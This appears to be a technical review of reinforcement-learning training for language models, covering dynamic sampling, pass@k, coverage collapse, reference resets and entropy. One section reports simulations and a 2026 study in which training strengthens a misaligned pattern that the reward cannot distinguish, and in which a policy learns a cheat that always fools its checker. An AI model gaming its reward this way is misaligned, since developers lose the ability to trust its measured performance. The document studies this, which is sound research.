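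Dynamic sampling discards the prompts that the model always fails, so the model can't learn from them. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this concentrates training on questions of medium difficulty, and proposes spending more samples on hard prompts instead. The number of samples needed rises quickly as prompts get harder. If the model answers correctly with probability $p$, collecting at least one right and one wrong answer takes $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$ samples on average, by the formula in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*. This is about 10 at $p = 0.1$ and 100 at $p = 0.01$.

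*Learning from Hard Prompts* objects differently, arguing that on hard prompts the filter amplifies the average penalty on wrong answers much more than the average reward for right ones. At $p = 0.01$ with groups of eight, a right answer is nearly always in a mixed group, but a wrong answer is in one only about 7% of the time. Dropping uniform groups therefore makes the average penalty on the remaining wrong answers about 15 times larger. I think this objection is weaker than it sounds, since the filter only removes zeros from the average. The advantages in the remaining groups don't change, and they still sum to zero within each group.

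### Helping the model solve prompts it always fails

Ding (2026), in *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)*, tries to recover a training signal from all-fail groups. The method uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, the adapter, made of thin matrices. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the trainer picks out the prompts on which all 16 fail.
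2. Four quick SFT steps on the worked solutions to those prompts train a temporary adapter.
3. The model, with the adapter attached, tries the failed prompts again.
4. Any right answers replace failed ones in the batch.
5. GRPO updates the original weights on this batch, and the trainer discards the adapter.

Over five runs of a model with 1.5 billion weights, every answer was wrong in 10,864 groups, and the adapter produced at least one right answer for 43% of these groups. Just 5.8% of the new answers were right, but one right answer is enough to give a group non-zero advantages. Ding measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right, on four maths benchmarks with four values of $k$. The average of these 16 scores rose from 56.1 to 59.9, and accuracy with a single try rose by 1.3 to 4.7 points on every benchmark.

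The new answers come from the model with its adapter, but the update applies to the model without it. Ding corrects for this with probability ratios like those in PPO. An exact correction would recover the original model's expected gradient, which is tiny on these prompts, so the adapter could only make the estimate of that gradient less noisy. Ding's correction is inexact because it keeps only the successful new answers and clips the ratio at each token. The stronger push toward right answers may come partly from these approximations.

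Each score is the best that a run reached at any point in training, chosen separately for each measure, and three of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each. The method needs full worked solutions, which many datasets lack. The baseline ran without dynamic sampling and never used the worked solutions, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of restoring a gradient from the benefit of the extra information.

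## Reward rises while the best answer becomes rarer

Policy gradient training can raise a model's average reward while making the model less likely to produce the right answers to some questions. Researchers look for this by comparing the trained model with its base model on pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ tries. This is ordinary accuracy when $k = 1$, but when $k$ is in the hundreds it is closer to the share of questions the model can solve at all.

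Pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls. Suppose a base model solves one question 30% of the time and another 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Averaged over the two questions, pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to about 61%.

### Trained models and base models at large k

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Most of the maths models came from a public collection of models trained by applying GRPO directly to base models, using questions from GSM8K and MATH. The base models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and LLaMA-3.1 with 8 billion.

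The trained models were ahead at $k = 1$, but the base models caught up as $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, one of the maths benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, one trained model led by nearly 30 points at $k = 1$, but its base model overtook it at larger $k$. The programming and image tests showed the same pattern.

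Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from the olympiad-level Omni-MATH collection, sampling eight answers per problem and using no KL penalty. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH.

| Model | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
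| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

*Scores in percent.*

After 450 steps, the trained model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 test problems than the base model at $k = 256$, although its single-try accuracy had nearly tripled. The results from early in training are much less clear. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms in the same setting, and three of them (PPO, REINFORCE leave-one-out and Reinforce++) scored slightly above the base model on the Omni-MATH test at $k = 256$. All six scored above it on MATH500. The paper's claim that base models consistently score higher at large $k$ is therefore too strong. Its evidence better supports the narrower claim that pass@256 fell during this one GRPO run.

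The base models were also at a disadvantage at $k=1$ because they received no worked examples in the prompt, and without them they often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text. Part of the gain in single-try accuracy may come from learning the format.

The lists of solved problems are more informative than the averages. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a subset of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model never solved.

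A model can get a maths problem right by guessing, especially when it has a thousand tries and the answer is a whole number below 1,000. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the right answers to the hardest problems. On AIME24, they found at least one valid solution from the base model on five of the six problems they could judge, and from the trained model on four of six. The check was not very strict. One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905, and the errors cancel. The programming results are more reliable because a wrong program rarely passes every test.

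Less varied output explains only part of the gap. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. By contrast, a model trained to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat the base model at every $k$.

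### The reply from prolonged training

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR doesn't create new reasoning abilities, but they leave open whether longer training could. Liu, Diao and colleagues claim that it does in their 2025 paper, *Prolonged Reinforcement Learning Expands Reasoning Boundaries in Large Language Models*. Their method, ProRL, keeps a KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent version of the model. According to Huang and colleagues, this is because a penalty toward a fixed reference can come to dominate the loss and slow learning.

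Later work has addressed the same claim. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems in a planned order, called a curriculum, can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that models learn new skills during reinforcement learning by combining old ones.

These claims conflict less than they seem to, because whether an ability counts as "beyond the base model" depends on how many samples the base model gets. If the base model fails 1,024 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Training that raises the rate from 0.3% to 50% is useful whether or not the ability counts as new.

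Results on longer training differ. Pass@256 fell over 450 steps in the run by Yue and colleagues, whereas ProRL reports that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. ProRL also resets the reference policy during training, so its result doesn't show whether the longer training or the resets caused the expansion, though the theory of coverage gives a reason to suspect the resets.

### Coverage and best-of-N sampling

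Huang and colleagues define the coverage of a policy $\pi$ as

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^\star_x \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}^\star_x$ is the set of answers that earn the highest possible reward on the prompt $x$. A model that gives a best answer with probability $p$ needs $1/p$ samples on average to produce one, so $\mathcal{C}_\pi$ is the average number of samples needed per prompt. Lower is better. The hardest prompts dominate this average, so in the two-question example coverage worsens from about 27 to about 500 even though accuracy nearly triples.

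The natural baseline is *best-of-N sampling*, which draws $N$ answers from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing any weights. The chance that it misses a best answer is at most $\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}/N$, so the number of samples needed grows only in proportion to the base model's coverage, $\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}$.

Huang and colleagues call a training algorithm *coverage-preserving* if the samples and gradient steps it needs grow at most polynomially with the base model's coverage and the inverse of the permitted error. (The formal definition also allows for the complexity of the policy class and the permitted failure probability.) Unlike best-of-N, which always samples from the base model, a policy gradient method samples from a model that changes during training. If a best answer becomes rare along the way, good coverage at the start no longer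 helps.

### A step that raises reward and lowers the best answer's probability

Suppose three answers have probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 and rewards 1, 0.9 and 0. The expected reward is 0.82. The gradient on each logit is the answer's probability times its advantage. One exact gradient step with learning rate 1 raises the expected reward to about 0.831 but lowers the best answer's probability from 0.1 to about 0.097.

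| Answer | Probability | Reward | Gradient on logit | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.1 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.097 |
| Nearly best | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.064 | 0.815 |
| Bad | 0.1 | 0 | −0.082 | 0.088 |

Expected reward rises to about 0.831, but the best answer becomes less likely. Its logit rises because its advantage is positive, but for a small step, an answer gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average of all the logit changes. That average is about 0.045 here, and the best answer's logit rises by only 0.018.

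If the steps continue, the best answer's probability falls for about 30 steps, to 0.075, while expected reward climbs to 0.89. By then the bad answer is rare, so the average reward is close to 0.9 and the nearly best answer has almost no advantage left. The best answer's probability then starts to rise again. Coverage worsens only from 10 to about 13 here, but it can worsen far more from other starting points.

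### The exponential worst case

Theorem 2.1 of Huang and colleagues describes such a starting point for a single prompt, a lookup-table policy and a target reward at most $\varepsilon$ below the best possible, where $\varepsilon \le 1/64$.

- The best answer has reward 1 and starts with probability 1/6.
- A second answer has reward $1 - 3\varepsilon$ and starts with probability 1/3.
- About $1/\varepsilon$ bad answers have reward 0 and share the remaining probability of 1/2 equally.

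Initial coverage is 6, so 26 samples from the base model contain the best answer with 99% probability. Before REINFORCE can reach the target and stay there, it passes through a policy whose coverage is between $\tfrac{1}{7}e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}$ and $3e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}$. Expected reward rises at every step of this *coverage collapse*. The lower limit is about 390 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and more than ten billion for $\varepsilon = 0.0001$.

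The best answer becomes rarer because there are so many bad answers. Each bad answer is rare, so its logit falls very slowly, and the whole group takes a long time to disappear. During that time, the average reward stays low enough that the two good answers have almost the same advantage. The second answer starts out twice as likely as the best one, so its logit rises about twice as fast and its lead keeps growing.

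Following the direction of steepest increase in expected reward is enough to produce the collapse. The theorem assumes exact gradients, so there is no sampling noise, and its construction has no interference between prompts.

Recovery is slow for a reason that takes one line to derive. Let $\pi_\star$ be the probability of a unique best answer and $J^\star$ its reward. The gradient on its logit is $\pi_\star(J^\star - J)$, and the whole gradient is at least as long as this one component, so

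$$J^\star - J \;\le\; \frac{1}{\pi_\star}\, \|\nabla J\|$$

This is a simple case of a Łojasiewicz-type inequality, which limits how far a function can be from its maximum when its gradient is small. If $\pi_\star$ is 0.1, a gradient of length 0.001 guarantees that the policy is within 0.01 of the best reward. If $\pi_\star$ is one in a million, the same gradient guarantees nothing useful. The policy can then be far from the best reward and still have a small gradient, because almost every answer it gives earns the same reward, as in the earlier bound based on reward variance.

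The exponential delay barely lowers average reward, because while it lasts the policy mostly gives an answer whose reward is only $3\varepsilon$ below the maximum. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the shortfall is about 0.003. The larger problem is that the best answer has become hard to sample. Huang and colleagues also simulated a modified version in which the second answer earned 0.8. There the plateau kept reward well below the maximum, and REINFORCE took 7,364 steps to reach 0.99.

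### Why a KL penalty to the base model fails

A KL penalty toward the base model does not stop the policy from abandoning an answer that the base model gives a sixth of the time, partly because the penalty has to be weak. A large coefficient $\beta$ keeps even the best penalised policy too close to the base model to earn a high reward. In the construction by Huang and colleagues, reaching the target requires $\beta$ to be at most about $2.2\varepsilon$.

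Another problem is that the divergence averages over answers that the current policy gives, so an answer that the policy has stopped giving contributes almost nothing. A policy that never gives the best answer, but otherwise keeps the base model's proportions, is only $\ln(6/5) \approx 0.18$ nats from the base model. The penalty does add a bonus to the effective reward of any answer that has become rarer, which is $6.9\beta$ for an answer now 1,000 times rarer than in the base model. But the gradient multiplies this bonus by the answer's current probability, so the penalty does little to restore an answer that has become very rare.

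Allowing a penalty lowers the proven minimum number of training steps in this example. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and a learning rate of 0.2, the minimum is about 680 steps if a penalty is allowed and about $4 \times 10^{25}$ without one. These are lower limits, not actual training times, and both limits grow exponentially as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

### Resetting the reference policy

Huang and colleagues propose using a strong penalty and moving its reference. Their scheme, Approximate Policy Mirror Descent, repeats two steps:

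1. Set the reference policy to the current policy $\pi_t$.
2. Train for a while on expected reward minus $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence from this reference.

Each round ideally produces a policy proportional to $\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)}$, as does a natural policy gradient step when the policy is a lookup table. This weights each answer's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, so the best answer always gains on the others. In the three-answer example, one exact round with $\eta = 1$ raises the best answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.116, whereas the plain gradient step lowered it to 0.097. After 21 such rounds, the best answer overtakes the nearly best one.

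With exact rounds, the shortfall in reward after $t$ rounds is at most $\ln \mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}/(\eta t)$. For a coverage of 6 and $\eta = 1$, 180 rounds are enough to bring the reward within 0.01 of the maximum. In the simulation where REINFORCE took 7,364 steps, resetting every 100 steps took 2,911, and resetting every 10 steps took 520.

Real training can only approximate the ideal result of each round, and errors build up. Huang and colleagues prove that if every round ends close enough to that ideal, nearly the same convergence rate holds, and on most prompts the policy stays at least half as likely as the base model to give a best answer. For 100 rounds and a base coverage of 6, the permitted divergence from the ideal is only about $5 \times 10^{-8}$ nats per round.

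They show that several seemingly practical methods can meet such a standard. In the table, $\mathcal{C}$ is the base model's coverage, $B$ measures the scale of the features and reward, and the bounds omit constants and logarithms.

| Method | What each round does | Gradient steps to get within $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-NoClip | Maximises reward with PPO's probability ratios and a KL penalty, without clipping | $\mathcal{C}B^3/\varepsilon^3$ |
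| KimiPO | Fits the log ratio of new to old probability to the reward minus its average | $\mathcal{C}^{5/4}B^{7/2}/\varepsilon^{7/2}$ |
| Rebel-OnPolicy | Fits differences in log ratio between two answers to their difference in reward | $\mathcal{C}B^3/\varepsilon^3$ |

KimiPO follows the objective used to train the large language models Kimi K1.5 and K2. It has no explicit KL penalty, but the old policy in its log ratio serves as a moving reference. Subtracting the average reward introduces a bias. The proof controls this bias by taking smaller rounds, which makes the bound slightly worse.

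A fourth method, PPO-Lite, adds clipping. In the analysis, clipping limits how much data the method needs when probability ratios become large, but doesn't by itself make the optimisation easier. It remains an open question whether clipping alone can preserve coverage. The PPO and GRPO variants in these proofs are simplified. They use raw rewards instead of estimated advantages, so they leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

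The step counts in the table depend on strong assumptions. The theory treats a whole answer as one action and covers only tasks that end after one answer. It assumes that the model is a softmax layer on frozen features and that the reward is a linear function of the same features. A language model that changes its internal features during training satisfies neither condition.

Common practice also differs from the scheme in that many projects take only one to four steps per batch and omit the KL penalty entirely. At the moment of a reset, the policy and the reference are identical, so the gradient of the penalty is zero. A trainer that reset after every gradient step would therefore be running plain REINFORCE. The scheme's benefit comes from the later steps in a round, after the policy has moved away from the reference. Methods such as ProRL and DeepSeek-R1, which keep one reference for longer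 before replacing it, match the theory more closely.

### Does coverage collapse explain the pass@k results?

The theorem assumes a second answer that is nearly as good as the best one. There is no such answer when a checker gives 1 for right and 0 for wrong. On a single prompt with this reward, the expected reward $J$ is the probability of a right answer, so coverage is $1/J$ and improves whenever reward rises.

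Averaged over many prompts, reward can rise while coverage falls, as in the two-question example. But in a lookup table, where each prompt has its own parameters, small exact gradient steps can't lower the success rate on any prompt. The fall in pass@256 that Yue and colleagues measured must therefore involve something the theorem leaves out. Shared weights are an obvious candidate, since an update that helps on common questions can change the answers to rare ones. Small samples, clipping and Adam could also contribute.

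In both the pass@k results and the theorem, reward rises while some right answers become rarer, but so far they are evidence for two different mechanisms. The theorem applies more directly to graded rewards, such as scores from a learned reward model. Huang and colleagues expect collapse to persist under the noise and complexity of real training, but their simulations don't test this because they use exact gradients on a small constructed example. A direct test would be to train the same language model with and without resets, on the same data and for the same number of steps, and track its success rate on each hard question.

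### Training on older samples

Another way to keep the best answer from becoming rarer is to train on older samples, contrary to the usual advice to use fresh ones. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of REINFORCE that draws answers from a frozen copy of the policy and updates the copy once every $S$ gradient steps, without correcting for the difference between the copy and the current policy. With $S = 1$, it is ordinary REINFORCE.

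With a large $S$, each stage amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the old policy's answers, weighted by reward. The policy moves toward a fixed target distribution, in which each answer's probability is proportional to its old probability times its reward. In the three-answer example, this target gives the best answer a probability of $0.1/0.82 \approx 0.122$, so fitting it fully raises the best answer's probability, as an exact reset round does.

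Wang and colleagues proved that, for lookup-table policies with positive average rewards and exact gradients, the method converges to the best answer for any fixed $S$ if the learning rate is small enough. The shortfall in reward eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of gradient steps. The choice of $S$ changes the length of an initial phase but not this rate.

That initial phase can be very long if the best answer starts out rare. With $K$ possible answers and a starting probability $x$ for the best one, ordinary REINFORCE needs at least on the order of $x^{-(K-1)}$ steps. Choosing $S$ in proportion to $1/x$ reduces this to at most the order of $x^{-1}\ln(1/x)$. For three answers and $x = 0.001$, these bounds are a million and about 7,000 steps, ignoring constants. In simulations with 10 and 100 answers and a second-best reward of 0.7, ordinary REINFORCE stalled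 0.3 below the maximum reward, while the version with $S = 512$ kept improving and almost reached the maximum.

Wang and colleagues' result covers a weak starting policy, but Huang and colleagues showed that a good one can also fail. Both analyses suggest that holding a target fixed for a while protects rare answers better than following the current gradient. However, the older-samples method has a weakness that ordinary policy gradients lack, because its target depends on the ratio of rewards. Adding 10 to every reward would make the weights of the two good answers 11 and 10.9, which nearly erases their relative difference. Wang and colleagues did not test their method on language models.

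### Between two equally good answers, the likelier one gains

Sometimes no answer is uniquely best. Suppose answers $a$ and $b$ both earn the highest reward $r$. Under exact gradient ascent with very small steps, the lookup-table formula gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b} = \frac{d}{dt}(\theta_a - \theta_b) = (\pi_a - \pi_b)(r - J)$$

As long as some worse answer remains possible, $J$ is below $r$. If $a$ starts out more likely than $b$, the right side is positive, so the ratio grows and $a$ stays more likely. The two answers have the same advantage, but training reinforces $a$ more because the model gives it more often.

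The size of the effect follows from two quantities that stay constant during training. One is $e^{-\theta_a} - e^{-\theta_b}$, because both terms change at the same rate, and the other is the sum of all the logits. If two right answers start with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2 and a wrong answer starts with 0.5, the right answers reach about 0.82 and 0.17 by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 0.01. Training has turned a 60:40 split between the right answers into roughly 83:17, even though both earn the same reward.

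This depends on using the plain gradient. A natural gradient step adds the same amount to both logits, so it leaves the split at 60:40. The best policy under a KL penalty also preserves the base model's split, whatever the strength of the penalty.

The research group Geodesic simulated this case with three answers, two of them equally good. With exact gradients, the good answer that started out more likely came to dominate. When the two good answers started out equally likely and the simulation used sampled answers, separate runs drifted toward different answers, depending on which one came up more in the first steps. Larger batches and smaller learning rates reduced the differences between runs.

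### Traits that the reward ignores

The two equally rewarded answers can also represent two ways of doing the same task. If a reward checks only whether code works, it does not depend on the tone of the reasoning that produced the code or the motive behind it. Training should then make whichever way was already more common even more common, although the two earn equal reward.

Geodesic modelled this with three internal patterns: one that usually fails the task, an aligned one that succeeds, and a misaligned one that succeeds equally often in training but behaves differently on new tasks. Simulations that started with different mixtures of the two successful patterns had indistinguishable reward curves during training, but only the run that started with more of the aligned pattern behaved well on the new tasks. In this model, a developer can't tell from the reward which pattern training has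 strengthened.

A good starting point protects less when the rewards differ. In another simulation, an honest attempt earned 0.8 on average and a cheat that always fooled the checker earned 1. If cheating was rare enough at the start, the policy learned the honest approach first, but switched to cheating with enough training. When training used sampled answers, some runs found the cheat early by chance.

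According to Geodesic, Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in language models. They used SFT on a mixture of transcripts to train models that combined several patterns of behaviour, then applied reinforcement learning and saw changes similar to those in the simulations. They also gave what Geodesic believes is the first proof that the more likely of two equally good answers becomes even more likely. Their experiment shows that the effect can occur in a real network, but the researchers had deliberately trained the competing patterns into it.

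A pretrained model's own traits may behave differently because they don't each have a separate logit, and an update that strengthens one may affect many others through shared weights. Geodesic proposes a more natural test in which a model is given a harmless habit, such as calling software bugs "goblins" in its reasoning. The test would vary how often the model shows the habit before training and measure how often it does so afterwards.

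## Output entropy falls during training

Policy gradient training also narrows a model's choices one token at a time. The usual measure of this is *entropy*, the spread of the next-token probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi_a \log \pi_a$$

Here $\pi_a$ is the probability of token $a$ in a given context. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and 0.69 nats when two tokens are equally likely. Researchers usually average it over the tokens in the model's own answers. If entropy gets very low, the model writes almost the same answer every time. A group of eight nearly identical answers will usually get the same reward, and GRPO then learns nothing from them.

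### An exponential fit between entropy and accuracy

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models on mathematics and programming. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeek-Math families and had 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The runs used no KL penalty or entropy bonus. In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling toward zero, while accuracy on held-out problems rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps produced 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy.

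Cui and colleagues found that a simple curve relates the two quantities:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

$R$ is the validation accuracy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each model and dataset. The predicted accuracy is highest at zero entropy, where it equals $b - a$. With the made-up constants $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.8$, accuracy is about 31% at an entropy of 0.5, 47% at 0.1 and 50% at zero. A model that has reached an entropy of 0.1 would therefore gain only about three more percentage points, however long training continued.

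The fit is close, with two constants describing more than 200 measurements per curve. Cui and colleagues fitted the constants on the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and predicted accuracy over the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. GRPO, REINFORCE leave-one-out and a third algorithm called PRIME all followed the same curve on Qwen2.5-7B, so the constants seem to depend on the model and the data more than on how the algorithm estimates advantages.

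However, a close fit doesn't show that the model gains accuracy *by* losing entropy. Two quantities that both change fast and then level off will often form a smooth curve when plotted against each other, whatever the connection between them. A better test is to keep entropy from falling and see whether accuracy still rises.

Jin, Gao and colleagues ran that test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025). They added an entropy bonus that grew stronger whenever entropy fell below its starting value of about 0.37. Entropy dipped, recovered and then fluctuated around that value. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems kept rising and ended higher than in the run without the bonus. The ceiling therefore applies, at most, to training that doesn't control entropy. Cui and colleagues limit their claim in the same way, and they add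 that entropy has followed different patterns in projects that used other models or answers the model didn't sample itself.

### The covariance formula

Cui and colleagues explain the fall with a short piece of algebra for a lookup-table policy. Suppose a training step changes the logit of token $a$ by $\delta_a$. To first order, the softmax changes the token's probability by $\pi_a(\delta_a - \bar\delta)$, where $\bar\delta$ is the probability-weighted average of all the logit changes. These changes in probability sum to zero, so the change in entropy is

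$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a \pi_a\,(\delta_a - \bar\delta)\,\log \pi_a = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi_a,\; \delta_a\big)$$

The covariance is over tokens drawn from the policy in one context. If the logits of already likely tokens rise most, the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

What remains is to fill in $\delta_a$. A natural policy gradient step adds $\eta A_a$ to each logit, where $\eta$ is the step size and $A_a$ is the token's advantage. A plain policy gradient step adds $\eta\,\pi_a A_a$. This gives

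$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log \pi_a,\, A_a) \quad\text{(natural)}, \qquad \Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log \pi_a,\, \pi_a A_a) \quad\text{(plain)}$$

For example, a policy might choose between two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, where the right token earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. If the likely token is right, the average reward is 0.8, so the advantages are 0.2 and −0.8. Because the average advantage is zero, the covariance between log-probability and advantage is the average of their product, $0.8 \times 0.2 \times \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \times (-0.8) \times \ln 0.2 \approx 0.22$. If the unlikely token is right, both advantages change sign, and so does the covariance.

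| Right token | Advantage of the likely token | Advantage of the unlikely token | Covariance | Entropy before and after a natural step of size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely (0.8) | 0.2 | −0.8 | +0.22 | 0.500, 0.478 |
| Unlikely (0.2) | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0.500, 0.522 |

With the plain gradient the covariance is 0.071 instead of 0.22, so entropy changes about a third as fast at the same learning rate.

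The rise in the second row is temporary. Once the right token's probability passes one half, it becomes the likely one, the covariance turns positive and entropy starts to fall. With only one right token, entropy ends near zero in both cases. The covariance determines the direction and speed of entropy's change at the next step, but a negative value early in training doesn't mean that entropy will stay high.

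According to Cui and colleagues, entropy falls from the start in practice because pretrained models are fairly well calibrated: the answers to which they assign high probability tend to be right. Results from Jin and colleagues support this premise. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned its right answers a higher average probability per token than its wrong ones. GRPO raised both averages and narrowed the gap between them, so the probability of an answer became a worse guide to whether it was right.

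### Testing the formula in real runs

Cui and colleagues checked the plain-gradient formula in one GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, with a single update per batch. They treated each whole answer as one action and computed the covariance within each group of answers. The covariance and the drop in entropy per step followed similar curves, starting large and then shrinking. The covariance stayed positive and was larger on easier prompts, where the model's likely answers are more often right.

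The abstract describes the two quantities as matching exactly, which is more than this comparison can support. Many quantities are large early in training and small later, so two such curves can look alike without one determining the other. The run also divided each answer's log-probability by the answer's length, which the theorem doesn't do.

Jin and colleagues tested the relationship at the level of tokens and found generally small rank correlations between the covariance and the drop in entropy. They recorded both versions of the covariance in five kinds of run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B: GRPO with one update per batch, GRPO with four, training on only positive advantages, training on only negative advantages, and their own method for controlling entropy. The run with one update per batch is closest to Cui and colleagues' setting, so extra updates on older samples can't fully explain the weak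 correlations.

Jin and colleagues suspect that the optimiser causes the mismatch. The formula assumes plain gradient steps, but real training uses a version of Adam, so the logits don't change in proportion to the advantages. They didn't test this explanation, but repeating one run with plain gradient descent would test it directly.

At least two other explanations are possible. The theorem's covariance compares different tokens in the same context, but a training batch contains only one sampled token for almost every context. A covariance computed from sampled tokens must therefore pool tokens from different contexts, so it measures a different quantity. The theorem also assumes a lookup table, so it leaves out the effects of shared weights.

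### What one sampled token does to entropy

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, worked out the effect of a single sampled token. If training raises only the logit of token $k$, by a small amount $\varepsilon$, then

$$\Delta H \approx -\varepsilon\, S_k, \qquad S_k = p_k\,(H + \log p_k)$$

where $p_k$ is the token's probability. $S_k$ is positive when $p_k$ is greater than $e^{-H}$. Rewarding a token above this threshold lowers entropy, and rewarding one below it raises entropy. Penalties do the opposite. In a context with an entropy of 2, the threshold is about 0.135, so rewarding a token with probability 0.3 makes the model more certain and rewarding one with probability 0.1 makes it less certain.

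A GRPO update also lowers the logits of the tokens that weren't sampled. Taking this into account gives

$$\Delta H \approx -\alpha\,\Big(S_k - \sum_i p_i S_i\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate times the probability ratio times the advantage. The sum is the average score of a token drawn from the policy, so the effect depends on whether the sampled token's score is above or below average.

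In the two-token policy, the bracket is 0.089 for the likely token and −0.355 for the unlikely one. Rewarding the unlikely token therefore raises entropy four times as much as rewarding the likely token lowers it. But the model samples the likely token four times as often, so the two effects would cancel exactly if both tokens had the same advantage. Wang, Xie and colleagues prove that this cancellation holds for any number of tokens when the samples come from the current policy.

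Entropy falls on average only if the advantages are related to the probabilities, as in the covariance formula, or if something outside this algebra is involved. A common informal explanation is that entropy falls simply because training rewards the tokens the model samples, which are mostly likely ones, but to first order that alone does not change entropy on average. When the likely token is correct, averaging the GRPO formula over both tokens and their advantages gives 0.071, the same as the plain-gradient covariance.

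### How an update on one prompt changes the others

Tomihari has an explanation of the fall that depends on shared weights. It uses the *neural tangent kernel*, a matrix that measures how much a weight change that alters the logits in one context also alters them in another. Let $f(c)$ be the vector of logits in context $c$. The kernel for two contexts $c$ and $c'$ is

$$K(c, c') = \frac{\partial f(c)}{\partial \theta}\left(\frac{\partial f(c')}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top}$$

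If the model samples token $y$ in context $c'$ and the answer earns reward $r$, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the logits in context $c$ by approximately

$$\eta\, r\, K(c,c')\,\big(e_y - \pi(\cdot \mid c')\big)$$

Here $e_y$ is a vector with a 1 for the sampled token and 0 for every other token.

A language model computes its logits as $f(c) = W\phi(c)$, where $\phi(c)$ is the feature vector just before the output layer and $W$ is the output layer's weight matrix. The weights in $W$ and the weights that produce $\phi$ contribute separately, so the kernel splits into two parts:

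$$K(c,c') = \underbrace{\langle \phi(c), \phi(c')\rangle\, I}_{\text{representation part}} \;+\; \underbrace{W\,\frac{\partial \phi(c)}{\partial \theta}\left(\frac{\partial \phi(c')}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} W^{\top}}_{\text{gradient part}}$$

The representation part is a number times the identity matrix $I$, so it can scale an update in another context but can't change which tokens the update favours. Suppose the sampled token had probability 0.6 and two others had 0.3 and 0.1. The vector $e_y - \pi$ is then $(0.4, -0.3, -0.1)$. If the inner product of the features is 0.6, the representation part changes the logits in the other context in proportion to $(0.24, -0.18, -0.06)$, even if that context concerns a different subject.

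The features of different prompts overlap so much in pretrained models that even the lowest cosine similarities among 500 prompts were positive, at 0.247 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.042 in Qwen2.5-3B. No pair had the negative overlap that would reverse the effect, so each rewarded answer makes its tokens more likely for almost every prompt. Tomihari argues that this strengthens the model's existing preferences and makes it more confident, because the model sampled those tokens from its own distribution.

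The argument has several gaps. Making a token more likely in another context lowers entropy there only if the token was already fairly likely. If it was rare, entropy rises. The argument covers only positive rewards, whereas a negative advantage makes the same tokens less likely across contexts. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group, so the effects partly cancel for tokens that appear in both good and bad answers. Tomihari measured the similarities at the end of prompts, with no answer text, and positions inside an answer may be less alike. The theory assumes plain gradient ascent, while the experiments used Adam.

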